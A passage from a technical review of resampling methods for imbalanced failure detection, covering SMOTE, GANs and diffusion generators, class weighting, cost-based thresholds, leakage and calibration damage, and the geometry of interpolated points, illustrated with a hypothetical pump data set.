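The new failure can lie in any direction from the group's average and, unlike with SMOTE, can fall outside the convex hull of the recorded failures. By default, K is one more than the number of features, because a smaller group may not show how the readings vary in every direction. With 10 sensors, K is 11 and each group has 12 failures. A group that starts from a type C failure therefore contains at least seven of other types, and the distribution fitted to it may cover a lot of normal operation in between.

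Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn from all the failures together. One neural network, the generator, turns random numbers into artificial records. A second network learns to distinguish these from recorded failures, while the generator learns to make that harder. After training, the engineer can produce any number of artificial failure records by feeding the generator more random numbers.

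Mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of record, is a common problem with GANs. In the pump data, 93% of the failures are types A and B, so a generator could do well by producing only those two types. CTGAN, a GAN for tables, counters a similar problem with rare categories by making the generator produce specified categories during training. This could help with failure types only if the table has a column for them.

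To train a diffusion model, the engineer adds random noise to recorded failures in small steps until only noise is left. The model learns to reverse these steps, and can then turn pure noise into synthetic failure records. It is usually a neural network, but ForestDiffusion, a version for tabular data, uses boosted decision trees.

Learned generators are slower than SMOTE. On one small data set, Sakho and colleagues timed rebalancing the data and training a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. The two steps together took 6.1 seconds with SMOTE, 7.2 with MGS, 32.8 with CTGAN and 306.3 with ForestDiffusion.

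### One generator for each failure type

Lazanas and Kampouropoulos (2026), in *Breaking the Homogeneity Assumption*, tested whether a separate GAN for each failure type works better than one GAN for all failures. They argue that failures such as overheating and tool wear have different physical causes and leave different patterns in the data, which a single GAN may blur together or partly miss.

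The study used AI4I 2020, a data set of 10,000 simulated manufacturing records, about 3.4% of which are failures. It trained four GANs, one each for heat dissipation, power, overstrain and tool wear failures, and pooled their output. A filter kept the synthetic failures that a separate classifier was least able to distinguish from real ones. The study split the data into 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for a single final test, and compared the four GANs with class weighting, random under-sampling, SMOTE and a single GAN.

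The scores imply that the test set had 1,500 records, of which 51 were failures. These are the results for a random forest, with the counts worked out from the reported recall and precision:

| Method | Failures found (of 51) | False alarms | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weighting | 30 | 0 | 0.835 |
| Random under-sampling | 47 | 171 | 0.724 |
| SMOTE | 40 | 36 | 0.752 |
| One GAN | 44 | 45 | 0.825 |
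| Four GANs | 45 | 34 | 0.857 |

The four GANs have the highest PR-AUC, and compared with the single GAN they found one more failure with 11 fewer false alarms. This is encouraging but weak evidence for specialised generators. All the results come from one split of the data, and a gap of 0.03 in PR-AUC could easily be chance with only 51 failures. The researchers also tuned each of the four GANs separately, so the multi-GAN method had more tuning as well as more generators.

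The comparison with SMOTE is even less fair. Lazanas and Kampouropoulos tuned the GANs to maximise the PR-AUC of a random forest on the tuning data but, as they acknowledge, left SMOTE at its default settings. They also did not run SMOTE on each failure type separately, which would have shown whether the benefit came from separating the types or from using GANs. With a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest gap between the classes, the four GANs and SMOTE scored almost the same, at 0.735 and 0.733.

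Class weighting, which creates no data, came second in the table. It found only 30 failures but raised no false alarms, so its threshold was probably too high for this task. Judging by its PR-AUC, a lower threshold would probably have found many more failures with a modest increase in false alarms, but the study does not report that comparison. Under-sampling and SMOTE took minutes to run, while the single GAN took more than 11 hours and the four GANs about 14.

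Separate generators also need enough failures of each type. The AI4I training set had roughly 240 failures, or about 60 for each generator on average. In the pump data, only type A has that many. Type B has 33, type C has five and type D has one. A GAN trained on that single record could do little more than copy it.

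## Whether resampling improves detection of known failures

An engineer who wants the pump detector to catch more failures can lower the decision threshold without changing the training data. Resampling is worthwhile only if it does better than that, and few published studies make the comparison. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 experimental studies of methods for imbalanced data. Only three of the studies compared their method with a moved threshold, and only one with plain class weighting.

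### The threshold that follows from the costs

Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm, and c_FN the extra cost of a failure that the detector misses instead of catching. If a record has probability p of being a failure, raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and raising none has an expected cost of p × c_FN. The alarm is at least as cheap when

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*From Data to Decision* (Ali, Prilepsky and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to set thresholds for detecting network failures. If a missed pump failure costs 200 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The formula does not include the imbalance ratio because p already reflects how rare failures are.

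The engineer can get the same alarms in other ways. Giving each failure a weight of 200 during training multiplies the predicted odds by 200, and balancing the classes multiplies them by 999. For a model that learns the probabilities correctly, these three detectors flag exactly the same records:

| Training | Threshold on the model's output |
|---|---|
| Original data | about 0.5% |
| Each failure weighted 200 times | 50% |
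| Classes balanced 1:1 | about 83% |

Engineers who balance the classes usually leave the threshold at 50%. For the pumps, that means flagging every record whose true probability of failure is at least 0.1%, which is right only if a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss costs 200 times as much, the alarms on records with probabilities between 0.1% and 0.5% cost more than they save.

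When the costs are unknown or the probabilities are unreliable, the engineer can try many thresholds on validation data, which the model did not see in training, and keep the best. Ali and colleagues choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and suggest searching in steps of 0.01. Those steps are too coarse for the pumps, where the cheapest threshold lies between 0 and 0.01. It is better to try each score the model gives to a validation record as a threshold.

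### Why G-mean favours resampling

Real models do not learn the probabilities perfectly, so resampling may also change how they rank records. To find out whether it does, researchers need a measure that does not reward a shift in the threshold. The most common measure in this literature, which 41 of the 71 studies report, is the G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate))

The G-mean ignores the base rate. Suppose the pump engineer lowers the threshold of the detector from the first section, with these invented results:

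| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found (of 100) | 90 | 97 |
| False alarms | 999 | 4,995 |
| G-mean | 0.944 | 0.960 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Total cost, in false alarms, if a miss costs 200 | 2,999 | 5,595 |

The G-mean has improved, although the crew makes five times as many needless inspections and the total cost has nearly doubled.

Intharah and colleagues describe a simple case in which balancing the classes maximizes the G-mean. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, the G-mean is highest when the threshold lies midway between the two averages, which is where a classifier trained on balanced data puts it. A new resampling method can therefore score well on the G-mean even if it separates failures from normal records no better than before.

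### The case for over-sampling

The best evidence for over-sampling is Kovács's 2019 comparison of 85 over-sampling methods on 104 data sets with four learners (nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a small neural network). Intharah and colleagues report that SMOTE did better on average than no over-sampling for every learner and on all four performance measures. The average ROC-AUC rose from 0.857 to 0.900 for the support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for the decision tree. Kovács had no method of his own to promote, which makes his comparison more convincing than most of the literature.

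These gains are large, and changing a model's threshold does not change its ROC-AUC. But a decision tree grown until its leaves are pure gives every record a score of 0 or 1, so it has only one useful operating point, and its ROC-AUC is the average of recall and 1 − false positive rate. Balancing the data moves that point and can raise the ROC-AUC even if the tree has learned nothing new. This may account for part of the decision tree's gain. It is a less likely explanation for the support vector machine, whose scores vary continuously.

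The comparison did not include strong ensemble learners, such as random forests or gradient-boosted decision trees, and did not test class weighting or a tuned threshold. In 2022, Elor and Averbuch-Elor compared weak and strong learners and concluded that balancing helped the weak ones but did not improve the predictions of the strong ones.

The choice of over-sampling method mattered much less than whether Kovács over-sampled at all. For each learner, the best of the 85 methods beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009 in average ROC-AUC. Such small gains are hard to reconcile with Intharah and colleagues' finding that 68 of 69 papers introducing a new method ranked that method best overall. In about half of the 71 studies they examined, the researchers had chosen settings using results on the evaluation data.

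### Comparisons with stronger learners

Intharah and colleagues also ran their own benchmark on 110 data sets with six learners, including a random forest and gradient boosting. SMOTE ran fully or partly on most of the data sets, so they could compare it with no resampling in 636 combinations of data set and learner.

| Measure | Share of combinations in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
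| F1 | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% |

SMOTE does well on the two measures calculated at a fixed threshold, makes no difference on average to ROC-AUC, and more often than not fails to improve the top of the ranking, to which PR-AUC gives the most weight. We would expect this pattern if SMOTE mostly moves the operating point.

The random forest results also show how simpler remedies perform. These are median differences from SMOTE, so a positive number means that the alternative did better:

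| Alternative to SMOTE | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling, default threshold | 0.000 | +0.006 | −0.046 |
| No resampling, tuned threshold | 0.000 | +0.006 | +0.039 |
| Class weighting | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.002 |
| Duplicating failures | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.010 |

The tuned threshold had an unfair advantage on G-mean, because the researchers chose it to maximise G-mean on the training data, while the SMOTE models kept the default threshold. SMOTE might have matched it if its threshold had also been tuned. Even so, an engineer can get the improvement in G-mean without creating synthetic failures.

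The median difference can also be zero when resampling helps on some data sets and hurts on others. In a further test, the researchers grouped 42 data sets into families by source, and SMOTE could run in 30 of these families. With gradient boosting, SMOTE raised PR-AUC by more than 0.01 in ten families and lowered it by more than 0.01 in five. Trying SMOTE is therefore reasonable if the engineer compares it with no resampling on validation data that has the original class proportions.

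SMOTE did worse with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training. On the 38 data sets where the comparison was possible, SMOTE lowered TabPFN's median ROC-AUC by 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032. Without resampling, TabPFN ranked records better than the random forest and gradient boosting, whether or not those used SMOTE. An engineer choosing between a new learner and a new resampling method should probably try the learner first.

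### Extreme imbalance

Sakho and colleagues compared no rebalancing with class weighting and ten resampling methods on 13 data sets. They trained random forests, measured PR-AUC, and repeated five-fold cross-validation 20 times. On 11 of the data sets, no rebalancing had the best score or was within one standard deviation of the best. The two exceptions were the most relevant to rare failures, because their minority classes made up 0.2% and 1% of the records.

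To study such cases, the researchers made other data sets more imbalanced by deleting minority examples. They selected six data sets, four of them altered in this way, on which some form of rebalancing clearly did better than no rebalancing. The table gives the PR-AUC for some of the methods, including MGS, their Gaussian generator from the previous section.

| Data set (minority share) | None | Class weighting | Duplication | Under-sampling | SMOTE | MGS |
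|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreditCard (0.2%) | 0.776 | 0.783 | 0.787 | 0.751 | 0.773 | 0.747 |
| Abalone (1%) | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| Phoneme (1%) | 0.198 | 0.211 | 0.200 | 0.086 | 0.224 | 0.269 |
| Haberman (10%) | 0.252 | 0.268 | 0.295 | 0.289 | 0.306 | 0.311 |
| MagicTel (20%) | 0.754 | 0.759 | 0.760 | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.750 |
| California (1%) | 0.298 | 0.283 | 0.277 | 0.207 | 0.242 | 0.322 |

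The strongest result here in favour of synthetic examples is on Phoneme, where MGS raised the PR-AUC by 0.071, or more than a third. Lowering the threshold could not have produced this gain, because a higher PR-AUC means a better ranking and the threshold does not affect ranking.

Sakho and colleagues picked these six data sets because some form of rebalancing beat no rebalancing on each of them, so the table overstates how often rebalancing helps. They also deleted minority examples only once for each level of imbalance. The 1% version of Phoneme has only about 39 minority examples, and a different method might have come out best with a different 39. Repeating the cross-validation 20 times does not remove that uncertainty, because every repetition uses the same 39.

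No single method was best on every data set. MGS was best on four but worse than no resampling on CreditCard, which has the minority share closest to the pump data's 0.1%. On California, which has about 104 minority examples, nearly the same number as the pump data, SMOTE lowered the PR-AUC from 0.298 to 0.242 and under-sampling lowered it to 0.207.

The results also depended on the learner. The differences between methods were smaller with LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting. With logistic regression, training without rebalancing remained competitive even on some of the extremely imbalanced data.

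### Scores inflated by leakage

Many published applications report much larger gains from over-sampling than these benchmarks do. One reason is that some researchers over-sample before splitting the data, which leaks test data into the training data.

If the pump engineer balances all 100,000 records with SMOTE and then sets aside a random 20% for testing, the test set will contain about 19,980 failures, of which only about 20 are recorded. The rest are synthetic, and each lies on the same line as about 160 synthetic failures in the training set. A detector that has only learned these lines will find nearly all the synthetic failures. It could miss all 20 recorded failures and still have a recall of 99.9%.

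Precision would also be misleading. Because half of the test records are failures, the pump detector's 8.3% precision would appear to be about 99%.

Even after the synthetic failures are removed from the test set, information leaks from the test set into training if the training set contains points made from test failures. SMOTE creates 998 new failures from each seed, and about ten of them lie within 1% of the distance from the seed to the partner. If the seed is in the test set and these near-copies are in the training set, the detector is tested on a failure almost identical to ones it was trained on.

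Intharah and colleagues read 110 applications of resampling in full. In 46 of them, the researchers had resampled the whole data set before splitting it, which gives the previous section's estimate of 37% when the sample is weighted by year. In another 23, the researchers did not say whether they had done this. The researchers calculated their results on resampled test data in 46 of the 110 applications, though not always the same 46. A separate search of the medical literature found eight studies that measured the effect of leakage by comparing resampling before and after the split. In all eight, resampling before the split inflated the scores.

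### Damage to predicted probabilities

The cost rule needs predicted probabilities that match how often the event occurs. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested how balancing affects the probabilities from logistic regression. They simulated 24 scenarios that varied the number of records, the number of predictors and the event frequency (30%, 10% or 1%). They ran each simulation 2,000 times and compared no correction with random under-sampling, duplication and SMOTE.

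Balancing never raised the median ROC-AUC, and under-sampling often lowered it. Balancing also made the predicted probabilities far too high. The researchers measured this with the calibration intercept, the number to add to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average. Its median was close to zero without balancing but −4.5 or lower with balancing when the event occurred in 1% of cases, which means that the predicted odds were at least 90 times too high.

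This almost exactly matches the formula in the under-sampling section. Balancing a 1% event multiplies the odds by 99, and the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. For a 10% event, the formula gives 2.2, and the simulated intercepts were −2.1 or lower. Most of the error in these models is therefore a known constant.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also built models to diagnose ovarian cancer, using data from 3,369 women with tumours, 20% of whom had malignant tumours. At a threshold of 0.5, the model trained on the original data found only about 30% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96% of the other patients. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training data, gave much the same balance between missed cancers and false alarms as resampling did. With either method, the models found between 69% and 75% of the cancers and correctly cleared between 74% and 78% of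 the patients without cancer.

The difference appeared when the researchers weighed the benefits and harms of decisions based on the models. Referring every patient to whom the balanced models gave a risk of at least 30% would send so many healthy women for specialist surgery that it was worse than referring nobody. These models had learned from data in which half the patients had cancer, which a doctor could not tell from the predicted risk alone.

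*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulations to other machine-learning algorithms. According to Intharah and colleagues, the models trained without balancing had equal or better calibration in every situation.

*Tipping the Balance* tested resampling on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients, using several kinds of learner, from logistic regression to TabPFN. SMOTE lowered the ROC-AUC by about 0.01 on average, and duplication and under-sampling changed it less. All three methods worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0.

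In the study's data on undiagnosed diabetes, 4% of people had the disease. Gradient boosting had a Brier score of 0.027 on the original data, 0.043 after SMOTE and 0.184 after under-sampling. Both resampled models gave worse probabilities than predicting 4% for everyone, which would score about 0.038.

In one case in the clinical study, under-sampling improved the ranking overall but made it worse at the top, where a crew or a nurse with limited time would look. For predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, it raised a random forest's ROC-AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but lowered the PR-AUC from 0.22 to 0.19 and worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

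Intharah and colleagues searched the medical literature and found 14 studies that compared calibration with and without over-sampling. Calibration was worse after over-sampling in nine studies and no worse in four, while one had mixed results.

### How large the damage is for tree ensembles

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found much less damage from SMOTE than the logistic regression studies did. Liu tested random forests and gradient boosting on five data sets with imbalance ratios from 1.9 to 70, and measured the damage by expected calibration error. This error is the average gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency across ten equal ranges of predictions, with more weight on ranges that contain more records.

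| Training | Average error, five data sets | Error at ratio 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.008 |
| Class weighting | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| Duplication | 0.064 | 0.010 |
| Random under-sampling | 0.186 | 0.395 |

Liu describes the downside of SMOTE as small, and it is small across the five data sets. But at an imbalance ratio of 70, only 1.4% of the records belong to the minority class, so an average error of 1.9 percentage points is larger than the base rate. An error of that size would matter to anyone using a threshold of 0.5%.

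Under-sampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395, and Liu attributes the increase mainly to the loss of data. That data set has only 34 minority examples, so balancing leaves about 50 records for training. As a control, Liu trained a random forest on a balanced random subset of the same size and got nearly the same error, 0.397.

This control does not separate the two explanations, because the subset matched the under-sampled data in its artificial class balance as well as its number of records. We would expect an error of 0.395 if the model predicted about 41% on average when the true frequency is 1.4%. The correction for under-sampling turns an output of 41% into about 1%, so most of the error could come from the changed proportions alone. A better control would apply that correction and measure the remaining error.

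### Whether recalibration repairs the damage

The studies disagree about how easily an engineer can repair the probabilities after resampling. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues re-estimated only the constant in their logistic regressions, using the original, unbalanced data. This brought the median calibration intercept back to between −0.07 and 0.03. The exception was a model with 24 predictors. Under-sampling left it only about 50 training records, too few to fit it without a penalty on large weights.

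Changing the constant could not fully correct the predictions, because after SMOTE, and to a lesser extent after duplication, they were also too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low relative to the average. Correcting this requires shrinking the log-odds as well as shifting them.

*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* examines a formula that directly corrects predicted probabilities after random under-sampling or duplication. In simulations and on data from a large stroke trial, the uncorrected models were very poorly calibrated, and models with the formula generally did better. The tests included logistic regression and tree-based models.

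Liu applied a formula of this kind to gradient boosting after SMOTE, and the calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu attributes this to the formula's assumption that only the proportion of failures has changed, whereas SMOTE also changes what failures look like. The small error before correction suggests a related problem. SMOTE adds many failures but places them all on a few lines, so a flexible tree model may raise its predictions sharply near those lines and hardly at all elsewhere. Dividing every prediction's odds by the same factor would then over-correct most of them.

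Learning the correction from held-out data worked much better. Platt scaling reduced SMOTE's average error from 0.061 to 0.021. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never decreases as the score rises, reduced it to 0.025. Both errors are below the original model's 0.052, but Liu did not recalibrate the original model, so this does not show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone.

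Fitting the correction also took 30% of Liu's training records, and the ROC-AUC of the SMOTE models fell from 0.867 to 0.848. Liu describes the loss as only 0.002, because the original model scored 0.850, but this comparison also shows that the whole gain in ranking from SMOTE had gone. For the pumps, holding back 30% would leave 70 failures for training and 30 for fitting the correction.

Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration did not always restore good calibration. This result and Liu's can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Recalibration changes the scale of the scores, but it gives all records with the same score the same corrected probability. If a model trained with SMOTE gives a start-up and a real failure the same score, recalibration cannot separate them. How well recalibration works therefore depends on whether resampling has changed only the scale of the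 scores or also their ranking, which varies with the learner and the data.

### Failure detection in optical networks

Most of the evidence so far comes from medicine and general benchmarks. Ali, Prilepsky and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-, In-, and Post-Processing Class Imbalance Mitigation Techniques for Failure Detection*, studied a problem closer to the pumps. Their data came from a laboratory fibre-optic link, where they used a switch to create artificial failures. The cleaned data contained 7,859 normal records and 194 failures, an imbalance ratio of about 41. The detector used the error rate and the signal-to-noise ratio at each end of the link.

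A random forest trained on the original data had an average F1 score of 0.766 over 100 runs. The researchers then compared different remedies:

| Remedy | Improvement in F1 | Approximate F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random under-sampling | 12% | 0.86 |
| Best ensemble of models trained on balanced subsets | 13.6% | 0.87 |
| Adjusted threshold | 15.3% | 0.88 |

Under-sampling was the best of the methods that changed the training data, ahead of SMOTE and two neural-network generators. It also produced the fastest detector, because a forest trained on fewer records has smaller trees. Adjusting the threshold did slightly better than under-sampling and needed no new training data.

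The threshold had the same advantage here as in the benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, because the researchers chose it to maximise the measure they reported. They also do not say in the conference paper which records they used to choose it. If these included the test records, the 15.3% is too high. The lead over under-sampling is so small that this error could account for it, so it is safest to conclude that the two remedies performed about equally well.

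The longer study by Ali and colleagues includes a different task, in which a neural network classifies a link as normal or as having one of five kinds of failure. Synthetic data did far better on this task. The best neural-network generator raised the F1 score by 24.2%, from a baseline of 0.775 to about 0.96, while adjusting thresholds had little effect.

One reason may be that the classes in this task were, on average, much better separated than those in the detection task, where failures and normal records overlapped heavily and the same kind of generator gave little improvement. Three of the six classes here overlapped considerably, but a generator could learn each of the other three without confusing it with the rest. The rarest of the six also had 152 recorded examples, more than all five failure types in the pump data combined. Part of the gain may come from longer training, since a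 larger data set gives a neural network more updates per pass through the data.

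## Where interpolated examples can lie

SMOTE places each synthetic failure between two recorded ones, so the recorded failures determine every position that a synthetic one can take.

### Two limits that follow from the rule

Write s for the seed, p for the partner and w for the random number between 0 and 1. The new failure is

s + w(p − s) = (1 − w)s + wp

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the seed and the partner, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. As w goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the seed to the partner.

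The convex hull of the failures is the set of all weighted averages of the recorded failures, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. A SMOTE point always lies in the hull because it is one of these averages, with at least 98 of the 100 weights equal to zero.

The equation also holds for each sensor separately. If the pressure is 2 bar at the seed and 3 bar at the partner, the new pressure is 2 + w bar. Each sensor's synthetic readings therefore stay between its lowest and highest readings in the recorded failures. Sensor 10 stayed in its normal range in all 100 recorded failures, so it also stays there in all 99,800 synthetic ones.

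The limit on sensor readings is more robust than the hull limit. If the engineer follows the 2002 pseudo-code and draws a separate w for each sensor, every reading still lies between two recorded readings. But the point can land anywhere in the box with the seed and partner at opposite corners, and parts of that box may be outside the hull. Running ordinary SMOTE again on its own output breaks neither limit, because an average of averages is still an average of the recorded failures. Some variants do break them. Intharah and colleagues define the SMOTE family to include methods that extend the line beyond the partner or fill a region around it.

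Interpolation also preserves linear relations between sensors. If inflow equals outflow in every recorded failure, it does in every synthetic one. But interpolation can violate non-linear relations. Suppose a third sensor always shows the product of the first two, and two failures have the readings (2, 6, 12) and (6, 2, 12). The point halfway between them, (4, 4, 12), is inside the hull, but no pump could produce these readings because 4 × 4 is 16.

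### Along the edges of a triangle

SMOTE also leaves most of the hull empty. For example, suppose three failures with two sensor readings each lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and k = 2. Their hull is the whole triangle, but SMOTE combines only two records at a time, so every synthetic failure lies on one of the three edges. None can lie at the centre, (1/3, 1/3), which is the average of all three corners.

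Sakho and colleagues make the same point about failures that cluster near the corners of a triangle. The edges may then be empty too. With ten failures at each corner and k = 5, every partner is at the same corner as its seed, so SMOTE creates nothing between the corners.

Stocksieker, Pommeret and Charpentier (2023) write out the full distribution of SMOTE's synthetic points in *Generalized Oversampling for Learning from Imbalanced Datasets and Associated Theory*. With n failures and k neighbours for each, there are n × k equally likely pairs of seed and partner, and the new point is drawn uniformly from the segment between them. The pumps give 500 pairs, each with a probability of 0.2%. They object that the neighbours alone determine the directions in which SMOTE can place new points, and propose adding random noise around each segment so that the points can reach the rest of the space.

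The pattern of lines is so regular that an outsider can use it to tell synthetic examples from recorded ones. *SMOTE and Mirrors* (Ganev, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) assumes that readings are continuous and that no three recorded minority examples lie on one line. If three points do lie on a line, the middle one must therefore be synthetic. Removing all such middle points from a balanced data set leaves the recorded examples, and this method separated the two without error on eight data sets.

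A second attack uses only the synthetic points. It finds the lines they form, then the points where at least three of those lines meet, which are the recorded examples. It recovered 85% of the recorded examples on average, and all of them when the imbalance ratio was 20 or more, with no false reconstructions. A company that shares synthetic pump failures to keep its real ones private would probably reveal the real ones.

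### What happens as failures accumulate

If the engineer keeps k = 5 while the number of recorded failures n grows, each failure's neighbours move closer and the segments get shorter. Sakho and colleagues prove two consequences:

- The distribution of synthetic failures approaches the distribution of real ones, provided that k/n goes to zero.
- Each synthetic failure approaches its own seed, so SMOTE comes to resemble duplication. The proof assumes that all failures lie in a bounded region.

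Copies drawn at random from a very large set of failures also follow the distribution of real failures, so the first result is not a reason to prefer interpolation to duplication.

In a simulation, Sakho and colleagues drew minority examples uniformly from a square and measured the distance from synthetic points to the nearest recorded example, relative to the same distance for fresh examples. This measure of diversity rose with the number of examples for every k they tried except k = 5.

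The number of failures it takes before synthetic points become near-copies of their seeds depends heavily on the number of sensors, d. The typical distance from seed to synthetic point is of the order of (k/n)^(1/d). With n = 100 failures and k = 5, this factor is about 0.22 for two sensors but 0.74 for ten. Reducing it to 0.1 with ten sensors would take 50 billion failures. Near-copying is therefore a concern for data with few features or a great many failures. It is much less of a concern for the pumps, unless their sensors move together so closely that the readings effectively vary in only two or three directions.

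Sakho and colleagues also prove that the density of synthetic points falls to zero at the edge of the region where failures occur. They assume that this region is a ball and that the density of real failures inside it has an upper limit and a positive lower limit. A flat surface through a point near the edge can slice a thin cap off the ball, and any segment through that point has at least one end in the cap or on its flat face. As the point gets closer to the edge, the cap shrinks and becomes less likely to contain a recorded failure.

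The theorem guarantees very little at realistic sample sizes. For three sensors, k = 5 and failures spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, the paper's upper limit on the density of synthetic points is 0.89 × n × ε^(1/4), where ε is the distance to the edge. With n = 100 failures, this limit falls below the true failure density of about 0.24 only when ε is less than about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The actual shortage of synthetic points may extend much further in, but the theorem does not prove this. A larger k makes the points more varied but also widens the affected strip.

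Kamalov, Sulieman and Pedrycz (2026), in *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples*, remove the assumption of a bounded region, though their proofs cover only one continuous variable. They also show that the average distance between the synthetic point and its seed goes to zero if the variable has a bounded range. They recommend k = 1 because a closer partner makes the convergence faster.

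This advice conflicts with that of Sakho and colleagues, who want k to grow with n so that the synthetic points do not become copies. Both recommendations follow from the fact that the distance between a synthetic point and its seed shrinks, as in the proof by Kamalov and colleagues. Duplication makes that distance zero from the start, so fast convergence is not a reason to prefer SMOTE to duplication. Neither result shows which k gives a better detector.

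### Bounds on the detector's error

Two recent papers examine how interpolation affects a classifier trained on the synthetic examples. In *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025) bound how far a classifier trained with SMOTE can fall short of the best one of its kind, measured by average loss with the failure and normal classes weighted equally. The bound has a term of order 1/√n, the usual error from having only n failures, and a term of order (k/n)^(1/d), the error from interpolation.

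The proof's two main assumptions are that the loss changes gradually as the readings change, and that the failures lie in a bounded region with at least a certain share of them near every point in it. A failure type as rare as D meets the second assumption only if the required share is tiny, which loosens the bound.

Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, derive bounds for SMOTE and duplication. Only the SMOTE bound contains the term (k/n)^(1/d), which shrinks very slowly when there are many features, so they expect duplication to do better except in low dimensions. The duplication bound also needs weaker assumptions. The SMOTE bound requires bounded data and a loss that changes gradually, and they acknowledge that the requirement on the loss is restrictive for random forests, boosting and neural networks.

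This is a reason to doubt that SMOTE has an advantage, but it does not prove that SMOTE is worse, because both results are upper limits on the error and a method with a higher limit can still make fewer errors. The limit for SMOTE also contains the term (k × 5^d + 1)/√n, which is about 4.9 million for the pumps. That is more than two million times the largest difference in loss that the assumptions allow between any two failures, so the limit is too loose to be useful for 100 failures and ten sensors. The benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, in which duplication and SMOTE typically ranked records equally well, is better evidence for practice.

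### Lines between unrelated failure types

SMOTE ignores the cause of each failure, so some of its lines connect different types, as the over-sampling section described. Suppose the five pump failure types form well-separated clusters, k is 5, and each seed's 998 synthetic failures are divided equally among its partners. The number on lines to another type is then:

| Type | Recorded failures | Neighbours of the same type | Synthetic failures on lines to another type |
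|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 33 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 998 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 998 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 998 |

Only 2,994 of the 99,800 synthetic failures (3%) lie between two failure types, but all of them come from seeds of the rare types C, D and E. They make up a fifth of the synthetic failures made from type C seeds and all of those made from type D and E seeds.

Synthetic failures do more harm when they fall where pumps also run normally. Suppose the type D failure has a flow of 10 and a pressure of 2, and one of the failures it is interpolated with has a flow of 2 and a pressure of 10. Halfway between them, both readings are 6, which might be ordinary operation. If 50 normal records and 100 synthetic failures fall in that area, a decision tree could give it a score of 0.67 and flag every pump that runs this way. If no pump runs this way, the synthetic failures do little harm.

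*Weakly Supervised-Based Oversampling for High Imbalance and High Dimensionality Data Classification* (2020) plots a real data set, *yeast5*, before and after SMOTE. The data set has 44 minority examples and an imbalance ratio of 32.7. Many of the synthetic points fall among the majority examples or on the border. But the plot reduces the data to two dimensions, so some points that appear to overlap may be far apart in the full data.

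Reducing k to 4 would remove the type C lines and lower the share from 3% to 2%, but no choice of k helps D or E. Last, Douzas and Bacao (2017), in *Oversampling for Imbalanced Learning Based on K-Means and SMOTE*, propose clustering first:

1. Divide all the records, normal and failed, into clusters.
2. Keep the clusters in which at least half of the records are failures.
3. Assign more synthetic failures to the clusters where failures are sparse.
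4. Run SMOTE inside each cluster.

"Oversampling for Imbalanced Learning Based on K-Means and SMOTE" reports better results than other popular over-sampling methods in experiments with 71 data sets. Its method also creates more synthetic examples in clusters where minority examples are sparse. This addresses another weakness the paper identifies in SMOTE, that dense groups of minority examples stay dense and sparse ones stay sparse. In the pump data, types A and B account for 93% of the recorded failures, and SMOTE generates 93% of its synthetic failures from them.

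Clustering avoids most of the mixing but leaves out the rarest types. A lone type D failure surrounded by normal records falls in a cluster of mostly normal records, which the second step discards. An engineer should check which version of the method a software package uses, because the survey *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) describes the opposite rule, in which SMOTE runs only in clusters where the minority class is outnumbered.

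### Testing where the points have landed

A common way to check synthetic failures is to see whether the recorded example nearest to each one is also a failure. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, explain that this check is too lenient because the nearest example is often one of the two recorded failures from which the synthetic one was interpolated.

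One alternative to the usual check is to split the records into halves, generate synthetic points from one half and look for the nearest example in the other. On three medical data sets, the usual check passed 30, 14 and 19 of 91 over-sampling methods, while the split check passed none on any data set.

Interpolation did not necessarily cause all the bad points. When Hassanat and colleagues ran the split check on real minority examples, between 18% and 84% failed, depending on the data set, about the same as for the best generators. Their test counts a point as invalid if it falls where the majority class is more common, as real minority examples often do. It would therefore count a synthetic failure as invalid in the first section's decision-tree leaf, where 30% of the records are failures.

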